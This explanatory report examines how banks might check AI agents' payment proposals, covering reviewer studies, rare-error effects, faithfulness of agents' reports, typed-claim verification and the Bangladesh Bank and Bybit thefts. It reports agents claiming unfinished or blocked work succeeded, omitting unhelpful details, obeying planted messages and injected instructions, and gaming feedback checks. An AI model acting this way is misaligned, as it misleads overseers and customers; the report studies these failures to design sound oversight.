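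g = (average with new display − average with old display) ÷ standard deviation × small-sample correction

When participants correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from their average, was about 62 seconds. The 41-second difference is therefore −0.67 standard deviations, with the minus sign meaning less time. Small samples tend to exaggerate such differences, and correcting for this reduces the figure to −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

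| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to judge wrong answers that people caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7, when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With so few participants, all three intervals are wide. The first two include zero, so the display may not have saved time or improved accuracy. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

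The accuracy figures amount to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the old display and 37 with the new one. Based on the published averages, both extra correct judgements came from sound answers, of which participants accepted 22 out of 24 with the old display and all 24 with the new one. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. In a bank's terms, the unsafe approval rate stayed at 46% while the legitimate approval rate rose from 92% to 100%.

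The new display didn't make people miss more errors, but it made them more confident in their decisions when they did miss one. This matters in a bank because a checker who feels confident has no reason to ask a colleague. The fraud analysts who saw explanations also became more confident without making better decisions.

The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers based them on the agent's trace, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick, even though the checklist looked like an independent inspection. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One admitted to "sort of trusting the model is doing this complete search", which participants could not confirm from the trace.

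Participants could search the web, and many redid the task themselves. This could have reduced the difference in results between the two displays, and a checker with a long queue couldn't redo every task.

### Four approval screens

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked people to approve or deny a single pending action, the decision closest to maker-checker. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, 960 in total. Half of the proposed actions broke a restriction the user had set.

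In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. To recognize that the action is forbidden, the reviewer must know both the restriction and what the file contains.

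The simplest screen showed a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. In a bank, these details would be the payload. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete log of the agent's steps in time order.

The fourth screen contained the same facts as the log screen, arranged differently. The user's restriction came first, word for word. Below it, the screen showed the file's history beside the exact transfer awaiting approval. A consequence statement directly above the buttons said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The reviewer could open the log entries behind the statement. The statement didn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the action with the restriction.

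| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked evidence and consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Wrong approvals fell from 66 of 120 with the short description to 39 with the log. This is encouraging for banks, because they already have the exact payload and the customer's instructions.

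The experiment can't show which of the added facts mattered most after the payload, because the instructions and the log appeared together on the third screen. The restriction alone might have produced much of the benefit. If so, a bank could show the payload next to the customer's request or the limit in the loan agreement, without making checkers read most of the log.

### What the consequence statement added

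Comparing the last two screens shows the effect of the arrangement alone. Participants approved 39 of 120 wrong actions with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence statement. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the new arrangement cut the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points.

The 95% credible interval for that estimate runs from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, meaning that, given the data and the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies in that range. The range includes zero, so the arrangement may have made no difference. The researchers also didn't register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

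The evidence that it saved time is a little stronger. Decisions took about five seconds less than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. People also answered more comprehension questions correctly (82% compared with 77%), though this difference too could be due to chance.

Reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence statement, whereas Magentic-UI's new display made people surer of wrong answers. One possible reason is that the consequence statement was based on a separate record of what the agent had done rather than the agent's description of it. The study assumed that every statement was correct, and nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would notice a wrong one. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken summary could cause the overreliance it is meant to prevent.

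Some of the forbidden actions depended on a chain of earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 of these with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence statement, so the statement showed no benefit. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a file that passed through several intermediate versions, and propose showing the derivation step by step. With only 30 decisions on each screen, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

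For the Revlon payment, a good consequence statement might have appeared directly below the instruction to send the principal to the wash account and read "This entry would wire $893.9 million of principal to outside lenders." *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends telling people whether an action can be undone, so a bank's statement could end with "Nobody can recall this payment once it leaves."

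In the £180 refund example, a consequence statement built from the agent's log would still leave out the June refunds if the agent never opened those entries.

### A thousand proposals with ten errors

Half of the actions in this experiment were wrong, but a bank's agent should be wrong far less often. Suppose it submits 1,000 proposals and 10 are wrong. If checkers approved and refused at the same rates as the volunteers, the results would be as follows.

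| Screen | Wrong proposals approved, out of 10 | Sound proposals refused, out of 990 | Checking time at the median pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 5.5 | 82 | 4.5 hours |
| Exact action | 4.3 | 99 | 6.5 hours |
| Instructions and log | 3.3 | 124 | 10.7 hours |
| Consequence statement | 2.4 | 140 | 9.2 hours |

The consequence statement had the highest overall accuracy in the experiment, but its slightly lower approval rate for sound proposals matters much more when there are 990 of them. Checkers who see it stop about three more wrong proposals than those who see the short description, and they hold up 58 more sound ones, or roughly 19 for each extra error stopped.

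Saving £60 would not justify delaying 19 customers' refunds, so a bank could use the fuller screen only above a certain amount.

The table also shows that, with either the short description or the consequence statement, only about one in 20 refused proposals would be wrong. Staff who handle the refusals would soon learn that checkers are nearly always mistaken when they refuse. BNY's team drew a similar conclusion about its own reviewers. But if a manager responds by urging checkers to refuse less, the checkers will also approve more wrong proposals.

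### When errors are rare

The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if 1% of proposals were wrong instead of 50%, which is probably false. People looking for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people four times as likely to miss a target.

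Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this with professionals doing their normal work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to a hospital's screening queue. Even with these additions, only about 1% of cases in the queue had cancer. Later, six of the hospital's radiologists read all 100 in a single session, where half of the cases had cancer.

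The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the normal queue and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. They also raised fewer false alarms in the normal queue (20% compared with 27%), although that difference could be due to chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the queue were found by all six radiologists in the later session, so those seven weren't too faint to see.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, so it is unlikely to explain why they missed fewer cancers.

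When problems are rare, people want stronger evidence before they call something a problem, and they stop looking sooner. For a bank checker, stopping sooner is probably worse. A checker who opens the ledger can easily see that it supports a refund of £120 and not £180, but one who has found nothing wrong in the last 200 refunds may not open it.

If the rarity of errors increased misses by the same factor as in the hospital, checkers who saw the consequence statement would approve about six of the ten wrong proposals instead of 2.4, and refuse around 104 sound ones instead of 140. This is only an illustration, since reading a mammogram is very different from checking a payment. But a screen that looks good in a study with many errors could perform much worse in a bank, where errors are rarer.

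Results from other studies of agents fit this pattern. In Yan's experiment, 7 of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, and people who had to approve every action approved 40% of those. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command among many routine prompts, and 86% approved it. The two studies used different actions and different people, so the difference can't all be attributed to rarity. Yan's 40% also includes a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved and many users might have welcomed. Without it, the rate falls to 32%.

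Bank checkers have some advantages over the volunteers. They know the products, and their employer can hold them responsible for what they approve. But the volunteers made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, too few for boredom to set in.

### More reviewers or more errors

Adding reviewers won't necessarily compensate for rarity, because rarity affects them all in the same direction. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When the researchers told them that 10% were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority verdict of seven students slightly increased the share missed.

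If each of three independent reviewers is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is higher than p when p is above one half and lower when p is below it. So when each reviewer is more likely than not to miss an error, the majority of a larger group is even more likely to miss it.

Banks don't usually decide by majority, however. Under six-eye approval, either the checker or the final approver can stop a payment. If each independently misses half of the errors, together they miss only a quarter. The benefit shrinks when both miss the same errors, as Citibank's staff did. Letting either of them refuse also stops more sound payments.

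A bank could instead raise the share of errors in the checker's queue. If 10 of 1,000 refunds were wrong, and software cleared 900 routine ones and sent a person the other 100, including 9 of the wrong ones, that share would rise from 1% to 9%. The checker would also have ten times as long for each refund, but nobody would look at the tenth wrong one.

Another option is to plant proposals with known errors. Epping and colleagues tried something similar on a platform where people label medical images. They kept the real share of cancerous cells at 20% but varied the share among the practice images that gave people feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images were cancerous than when 20% were. Planting errors could also make checkers more suspicious of sound proposals, so a bank would need to watch the approval rates for both sound and flawed proposals.

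Planted errors may be more useful for measuring how many errors checkers miss than for helping them catch more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen everything. But Evans and colleagues point out that hidden test cases could measure how many cancers a screening service misses, and a bank could estimate its unsafe approval rate in the same way. If checkers approved 40 of 100 planted errors, the true rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between 30% and 50%. The planted proposals would have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, including the well-written ones, and the bank's software would have to block them even after a checker clicked approve.

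## Checking an agent's account against bank records

The software around an AI agent logs every action the agent takes, such as opening a file or running a command. The agent also writes its own account of what it did and why. A bank can compare this account with the log and with the bank's records of the customer's money. Most research on such comparisons covers coding agents, because developers have made thousands of these agents' sessions public.

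### What agents' reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents took 355,942 actions. The researchers split each agent's final report into separate claims and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. They then calculated omission, the share of actions that no claim matched:

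Omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions in the log)

Average omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, so the reports referred to about one action in eleven.

Much of this is because the reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so even a perfect report of that length would omit 93% of the log. Most readers also don't want to hear about every file an agent opened, so the figure doesn't show that agents hide their mistakes.

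The study shows that a reader can learn little from the report about what the agent did. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone, it scored an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. A report that omitted more was also a weak warning sign, since omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code than in others.

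If the rationale for the £180 refund doesn't mention a search for earlier refunds, the checker can't tell whether the agent searched and found nothing or never searched. The log would show whether the agent had opened the June entries.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the reports with the plans the agents had written beforehand. On average, agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps. When an agent had followed its plan, its report usually resembled the log more than the plan. The further the work departed from the plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). An agent that planned to look for earlier refunds but skipped that step might therefore write its report as if it had looked.

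This comparison is rough because the researchers sorted the steps into only six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. It shows that the order of steps in a report drifted towards the plan, but not that any particular statement was false.

### False claims about finished work

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure false claims too, but their method failed validation. Where simple rules couldn't match a claim to the log, they used a language model to judge whether the log supported it. They then checked 99 of these claims by hand and judged 36% to be supported, compared with 67% for the model.

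The two agreed on 55.6% of the claims, but they would have agreed on 45.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, adjusts for this:

κ = (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about how often agents make false claims. Most of the model's errors favoured the agent, which is a warning to any bank that plans to have one language model check another's rationale. (The omission figure also relied on this model, but a lenient judge would make omission look too low, not too high.)

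In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from the same collection by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They also analysed 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, and 69% overstated the agent's success.

One agent passed 225 tests, sent its work to the wrong place and reported "Done." Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the old version. The tests and the health check were real but didn't confirm what the agents reported, much like the "paid" status that reassured Citibank's staff about the Revlon transaction.

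Yang and colleagues then built a detector by giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the log and detailed guidance on the kinds of false claim they had found. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, compared with 60% when they simply asked the same model to find such claims. About 91% of its alarms were correct. This result is much better than the failed validation, although the same team designed both the detector and the rules for marking claims as false.

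A bank could use a detector like this to catch an agent that reports a search it never made. But the detector compares the report only with the record of the agent's session, so it can't catch an agent that skips a search and doesn't claim to have made it.

The closest evidence to banking comes from Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*. They gave 19 models ordinary office requests, including refunds and credits, in simulated companies, two of them in financial technology. Software blocked every change the agents attempted, and in most tasks it returned a notice that nothing had changed. In 290 of 2,304 completed runs (13%), the agent made a false claim, typically telling a customer or colleague that a blocked change had gone through.

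The researchers designed the tasks to invite misconduct, and the company behind the benchmark sells the simulation software, so 13% isn't an estimate for a bank's normal work. The differences between models are more useful. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had almost the same overall violation rate, but on refunds and orders GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 had 12. A bank would therefore need to test a model on the kind of work the model will do.

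In another task, the researchers asked agents for the status of a support ticket and told them to check two chat channels first. The ticket system recorded the ticket as solved, but the researchers had planted chat messages claiming that someone had reopened it. Agents reported it as open in 47 of 57 runs. A similar agent in a bank might accept a colleague's message that a manager had approved a refund, even though the approval system had no record of the approval.

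A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for training AI models. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye concluded that the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. The rationale for the £180 refund misleads in the same way, even though every charge it lists is real.

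### Reasons before an action

Coding agents write these reports after the work, while a maker writes a rationale before the payment. But a rationale often describes the preparation, as in "I checked the account for earlier refunds", which a bank can compare with the log. A rationale also gives reasons, such as "The letter waives all twelve charges." The bank can confirm from the log that the agent opened the letter, but not that the letter is why the agent proposed the refund.

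Agents may report more completely in banking than in coding. A refund might need five lookups instead of 59 actions, and the bank could require the agent to write a line about each. It is also easier to check amounts and dates against records than to check a claim that a program works. But a developer can run a program and see it fail, while a £180 credit looks the same whether or not the bank owes it.

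### Do stated reasons match the real ones?

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. These models write out their "thinking" before they answer. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55% of those cases, the thinking mentioned the hint but the answer didn't, and in another 12% neither mentioned it. The share of cases where only the thinking mentioned the hint ranged from 20% to 95% across models.

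Young detected these mentions by searching for words such as "professor" and "leaked", which can miss paraphrases. The thinking was also much longer than the answers, so it had more chances to include one of the words. Still, the result suggests that a customer's claim such as "your manager already agreed to this" could sway an agent that cites only the waiver letter in its rationale.

The agent's thinking would show the checker some of these influences, but it can run to thousands of words and may leave things out. Young cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which models' reasoning acknowledged some types of hint only about 25% of the time.

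Stated reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, according to research summarized in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). At other times it can be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing out reasoning after settling on an answer. For example, an agent may well need to write out a sum to add twelve charges correctly, but it doesn't need to write a paragraph defending a refund it has already chosen.

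Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give the best evidence that explanations do carry real information. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model would do in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, some of them about the results of a bank's marketing. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation for the first. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

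Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 30%, because the explanation would have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from another model that gave the same answer, which suggests that they reflect some information specific to how that model decides. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictions were wrong.

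Evidence from finance is weaker. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) asked four models how various facts would affect their predictions about loan repayment, bankruptcy and expiring licences. It compared their answers with the influences calculated by SHAP, one of the methods from the fraud analysts' experiments. The best model's answers matched 57% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. All four models were small and old, and they predicted the outcomes poorly, so the result is weak evidence about the agents a bank would use now.

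*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) suggests a more modest role for language models in credit decisions. It concludes that they are best at putting into words a ranking of factors that another method has calculated and people can audit.

A checker therefore can't assume that a rationale gives the agent's real reasons, or that it doesn't. This matters less for the £180 refund, because the bank needs to know whether it owes the money, and it can check that without knowing how the agent decided. The agent relied on the waiver letter and the twelve charges, so its rationale could be faithful even though the refund is £60 too high.

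### Turning the rationale into typed claims

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, take this approach in a proposal from July 2026. The agent still explains its action, but software ignores the prose and checks a set of typed claims, which are entries in fixed fields. Applied to a bank, the process would work like this:

1. The bank records what the request authorizes, including the type of action, the account and the maximum amount. Zhu and Wang call this record an intent certificate.
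2. The agent fills in the payload and makes its claims about the operation, target, amount, destination and policy.
3. The bank's software loads its own current facts, including the certificate, the policy and the exact payload. It never uses the agent's version of a fact to fill a gap.
4. The software compares each claim with those facts. The result can be a match, a serious contradiction, a lesser problem or "unknown" if a fact is missing.
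5. The most cautious result decides the outcome. One serious contradiction means deny. A lesser problem, a missing fact or a high-risk action means review by a person. The software allows the action only if everything matches and the risk isn't high.
6. The software combines this outcome with the bank's other controls, and again the most cautious result wins. The agent's claims can therefore never authorize a payment that another control would stop.

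For the £180 refund, the claims might look like this.

| Field | Agent's claim | What the software compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Refund | The operation in the payload and those the certificate authorizes |
| Target | Monthly fee on the shop's account | The account and fee in the payload and the certificate |
| Amount | No more than £200 | The £180 in the payload and the £250 authority |
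| Destination | The shop's account | The account that the payload would credit |
| Policy | The fee-waiver rule | The rules that the bank's policy system applies to this refund |

The agent also states how uncertain it is and how risky the action is, but these entries can only make the outcome stricter. The proposal goes to review if the agent reports high uncertainty or rates the risk below the bank's own rating.

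The agent must also cite the current request, policy and payload by their digests. A digest is a short code calculated from a record's contents, so it changes if the record changes. If the bank updates its policy while a proposal is waiting, the old digest no longer matches and the software denies the action. After a person approves a proposal, the software has to load the facts and check everything again. But the required digests don't cover the ledger, so they would all still match if a clerk had refunded another charge in the meantime. A bank would have to add a check for changes to the ledger.

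Typed claims could have stopped the Revlon payment, because the maker would have claimed that the principal was going to the wash account. As with a diff, this would have worked only if the software compared the claim with where the money would actually go, rather than with the PRINCIPAL box.

### The amount rule

For amounts, Zhu and Wang require that:

payload ≤ claimed bound ≤ authorized bound

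The claimed bound is the most the agent claims the action will pay. The authorized bound is the most the bank permits.

| Payload | Claimed bound | Authorized bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £180 | £200 | £250 | Pass |
| £180 | £150 | £250 | Deny, because the payment exceeds the claim |
| £180 | £300 | £250 | Deny, because the claim exceeds the authority |
| £280 | £280 | £250 | Deny, because both exceed the authority |
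| £180 | None | £250 | Review, because the claim is missing |

An ordinary payment limit would already compare £180 with £250. The claimed bound adds a check that the agent's description is consistent with its payload, which matters if a checker will read the description. The software can detect a mismatch without determining which of the two is wrong, but an agent that makes the same mistake in both will pass.

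This happens with the shop owner's refund. The bank owes her £120, but a £180 refund passes because the authorized bound is £250, the most the agent may refund. If software instead set the bound from the charges and refunds in the ledger, the bound would be £120, and the software would deny the £180 refund whatever the agent claimed. The rule is much more useful when the authorized bound is the amount owed rather than a general spending limit.

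### What the tests showed

Zhu and Wang tested their software on 136 scenarios, 17 versions of each of eight tasks. They designed 96 to contain a serious contradiction, 32 to need review and eight to be sound. They also tested three weaker designs.

| Design | Contradictions allowed, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Any written justification | 60 |
| All fields present, but not compared with facts | 55 |
| Some claims compared with the payload only | 35 |
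| Full comparison with the bank's facts | 0 |

Requiring the agent to fill in a form worked only slightly better than accepting any written justification. Most of the benefit came from checking the form's entries against bank records.

Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios and the correct outcomes from the same rules that the software follows. The zero therefore shows that the software applies its rules correctly, but not how many real errors those rules would catch. Both researchers work with Accentrust, which maintains related software, and they declare this as a potential competing interest.

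They also used 23 proposals based on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public test of attacks on AI agents. In 12 of these, an attacker's instructions had led to a payment the user hadn't requested. Even the weakest design let none of the 12 through without review, because it sent every high-risk payment to a person. The full design denied them outright. Outright denial could still be a real gain for a bank, because people approved 24% of forbidden actions even with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. At that rate, they would approve about three of the 12.

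In another test, four language models filled in the forms for 12 invented tasks. The software reached the expected outcome on 71 of 96 first attempts. Of the 25 failures, 17 came from one small model that often produced invalid forms, and eight occurred when a provider's service failed. Giving the models feedback and another try didn't improve the results overall.

Feedback can also teach an agent how to pass the check. If the software reports that £150 is too low, the agent can change its claim to £200 without looking at the refund again. Zhu and Wang recommend giving the agent less detail than the bank's auditors get. A bank could also send a person any proposal that failed its first check, along with the original claims.

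None of these tests included human reviewers, and the researchers didn't test what happens after someone approves a proposal. They warn that a verified packet could make a reviewer more confident even when the bank's own facts are wrong. This concern is worth taking seriously because the green ticks in Magentic-UI's display made people surer of their mistakes. The researchers recommend measuring the unsafe approval rate instead of trust.

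### When everything matches but the refund is wrong

A refund can match every claim the agent makes even if the customer isn't eligible for it. In the *trajectory-judge* (2026) test environment, the refund tool checks that the order exists, that nobody has already refunded it, and that the amount is above zero and no more than the order's total. It doesn't check eligibility, so it will refund an order that is months past the refund deadline.

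A bank can close part of this gap by turning more conditions into facts that software can check, such as deadlines, earlier refunds and the amount still owed. Other conditions need judgement. If a letter waives fees "while your account remains in good standing", someone has to decide whether one missed payment ended the waiver. It would help to ask the checker that question directly, beside the letter, instead of asking them to approve a packet in which everything else matches.

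The intent certificate is another weak point, because Zhu and Wang assume it is correct. A person or program has to turn the shop owner's email into a record of what she requested and how much the bank may pay. If a language model does this, it could misread the email or follow an instruction hidden in it, and the software would then check every claim against an incorrect record. Loan drawdowns should be easier, since the signed agreement already sets out the limit, the permitted purposes and often the account to be paid. The bank would still have to ensure that the agent, or someone who had taken control of it, couldn't alter those facts before they reached the software or the checker.

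## Bangladesh Bank and Bybit: a second view by a separate route

Comparing an agent's claims with bank records works only if nobody has tampered with the records or the screen that shows them. In 2016, thieves broke into the network of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and hid their payments from its staff. In 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved a transaction on a falsified screen, and the exchange lost about $1.5 billion. Neither case is about AI agents, but both show that a checker needs a second source of information that is separate from the systems an attacker may have compromised.

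### The missing records in Bangladesh

Banks send each other payment instructions through a messaging network called Swift. The thieves reached the computers that Bangladesh Bank used for Swift and sent "fraudulently authenticated" messages from them, according to IELR Blog's *U.S. Unseals Criminal Complaint Against North Korean Programmer for Cyber Attacks* (2018). The receiving bank had little reason to doubt the messages, since they came from Bangladesh Bank's own terminals.

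Around February 4 and 5, 2016, when Bangladesh Bank's offices had closed for the weekend, thieves tried to take $951 million from the bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The US criminal complaint puts the amount stolen at $81 million. Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide* (2021) reports that a US indictment from December 2020 puts it at around $100 million. The higher figure probably includes money the bank recovered.

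Printed confirmations of Bangladesh Bank's Swift messages should have exposed the theft quickly. The thieves delayed the discovery by disabling the printing, according to Treasury & Risk's *Swift to Start Reports Flagging Possible Fraud* (2016). In a statement that The Asian Banker published, Swift also warned customers about malware that hid the traces of fraudulent payments in a bank's local database.

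Thieves who can reach the computers behind both a printout and a database can make the two agree, so a careful employee could compare them and conclude that nothing is wrong. Swift still had its own record of the messages, and the malware didn't affect Swift's network.

### A report from outside the bank

In September 2016, Swift responded by announcing Daily Validation Reports, a subscription service to be introduced that December (Swift, 2016). Swift compiles the reports from its own record of a bank's messages. Activity reports give each day's totals by currency, country and counterparty (the bank at the other end). Risk reports pick out large or unusual payments and new combinations of senders and recipients.

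The reports show each day's figures beside a 24-month daily average, according to Swift's *Frequently asked questions about Daily Validation Reports*. If a bank normally sends $2 million a day to one country and sent $81 million there yesterday, its staff would see a rise of 3,950%.

Staff log in to Swift's website to read the reports, so the figures don't pass through the bank's payment terminals. The compliance department and the payments team can both read them, so compliance staff could spot a theft even if someone on the payments team had helped commit it.

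Swift's reports show which messages left the bank, but not whether anyone there meant to send them. CFO explains that banks can reconcile these reports with their own records of the transfers they intended to make. The bank's records need protection too, because if thieves can add their payments to them, the records will match Swift's reports.

Swift's *Features* describes reports on the previous day's transactions, so the service is much better at detecting theft than preventing it. A report covering the Thursday when the Bangladesh theft began would have arrived on Friday, during the bank's weekend, and would have helped only if someone had logged in to read it.

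Early detection still improves the chance of cancelling a payment or recovering the money. Some of Revlon's lenders returned Citibank's money when asked, but thieves won't, so a bank has to recover stolen money before the thieves move it.

The reports also show totals rather than every payment. An extra $50,000 would raise a $2 million total by only 2.5%, which could easily look like normal variation. Swift recommends the service mainly for small banks because staff have to review the reports by hand. Some larger banks send copies of their messages to a separate system and build their own reports from those copies.

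### What Bybit's staff saw and signed

Before the theft, Bybit kept the stolen cryptocurrency, ether, in a wallet that required several authorized people to sign each transfer. On February 21, 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed was a different one. Bybit said a hacker had gained control of the wallet and moved its contents to an unidentified address, according to the South China Morning Post's *FBI says North Korea stole US$1.5 billion*.

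According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, Bybit's employees realized something was wrong only after the money was gone. Investigators traced the falsified display to an outside supplier's wallet software. Five days after the theft, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed it to North Korea and asked other companies to block transactions involving the stolen money.

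Requiring several signatures protects against one careless or dishonest person. But if a falsified screen shows every signer a normal transfer, none of them has a reason to refuse it, and the extra signatures add almost no protection.

Citibank's staff misread the real entry that Flexcube showed them, whereas Bybit's signers could have read every word on their screens correctly and still been deceived, because the software displaying the transaction had been falsified. A diff or a consequence statement wouldn't have helped if the same software had displayed it.

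A bank would create a similar weakness if it let its agent produce the page where the checker clicks approve. An agent following an instruction hidden in a customer's email could show the checker a £180 refund to the shop while submitting a payload that paid someone else. Software outside the agent's control should produce that page directly from the payload.

### Approval for one exact payment

To prevent this kind of substitution, the checker has to see the amount and payee on a display that the maker can't alter, and the approval has to be valid only for those values. One protection can fail while the other works. Bybit's signatures were valid for the transaction its staff signed, but the staff didn't know what they were signing. If a checker sees a genuine £120 refund but the approval isn't tied to that amount, someone could raise it to £1,200 after the checker approves it.

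Software can tie an approval to a payment with a digest, a code calculated from the whole instruction. Zhu and Wang use the same kind of code to detect changed records. Simply adding up the digits of the amount would be too weak a check. £180 gives 9 and £120 gives 3, so the bank would notice a change from one to the other, but it would miss a change from £180 to £810, which also gives 9. A good cryptographic digest makes it practically impossible to find another instruction with the same code.

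In a bank, the process could work like this:

1. The bank's software calculates a digest of the complete payload.
2. A trusted screen shows the checker the amount, the payee and any other details that matter, all taken from that payload.
3. When the checker approves, the software signs the digest with a secret key that the agent can't use.
4. Just before the money leaves, the payment system calculates the digest again from the instruction it is about to carry out. If the two digests differ, it rejects the approval.

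Software should compare the digests while the checker looks at the amount and the name, because nobody can recognize a £180 refund from a long string of letters and numbers.

Any change to a payment after approval should cancel the approval, even if it only corrects a spelling mistake. This includes changes that would improve the payment, such as reducing the shop owner's refund from £180 to £120. The software can't tell whether a change is a correction or a fraud, and changing a single digit in an account number can send the money to a different person. If the old approval still counted, the bank's records would also show the checker's name beside a payment that the checker never saw.

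A bound approval can still be wrong. If the checker approves a £180 payment that should have been £120, binding ensures only that the shop receives exactly £180.

### The EU's dynamic linking rule

EU law already requires something similar when customers make payments online. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls it dynamic linking. It forms part of strong customer authentication, in which customers prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone.

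Article 5 of the regulation, in the chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, sets four requirements:

- The payer is made aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to that amount and payee.
- The code that the bank accepts corresponds to the original amount and payee.
- Any change to either one invalidates the code.

Banks must also protect the information on the payer's display from tampering throughout the process. As Bybit found, a valid signature gives little protection if the signer's screen shows false information. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, so banks can use digital signatures, one-time passwords or other cryptographic methods.

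When a customer approves a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees. Article 5 doesn't mention the amount for each payee. Suppose a company approves £5,000 for one supplier and £1,000 for another, and someone swaps the two amounts. A code that covered only the total and the payees would still be valid, although a digest of the whole batch would change.

The code's protection also depends on how much of the payee's account number it covers. The European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* (2019) records a question about whether part of the identifier is enough. If a code covered only the last four digits, about one account in 10,000 would match by chance, and a thief might be able to find or open one.

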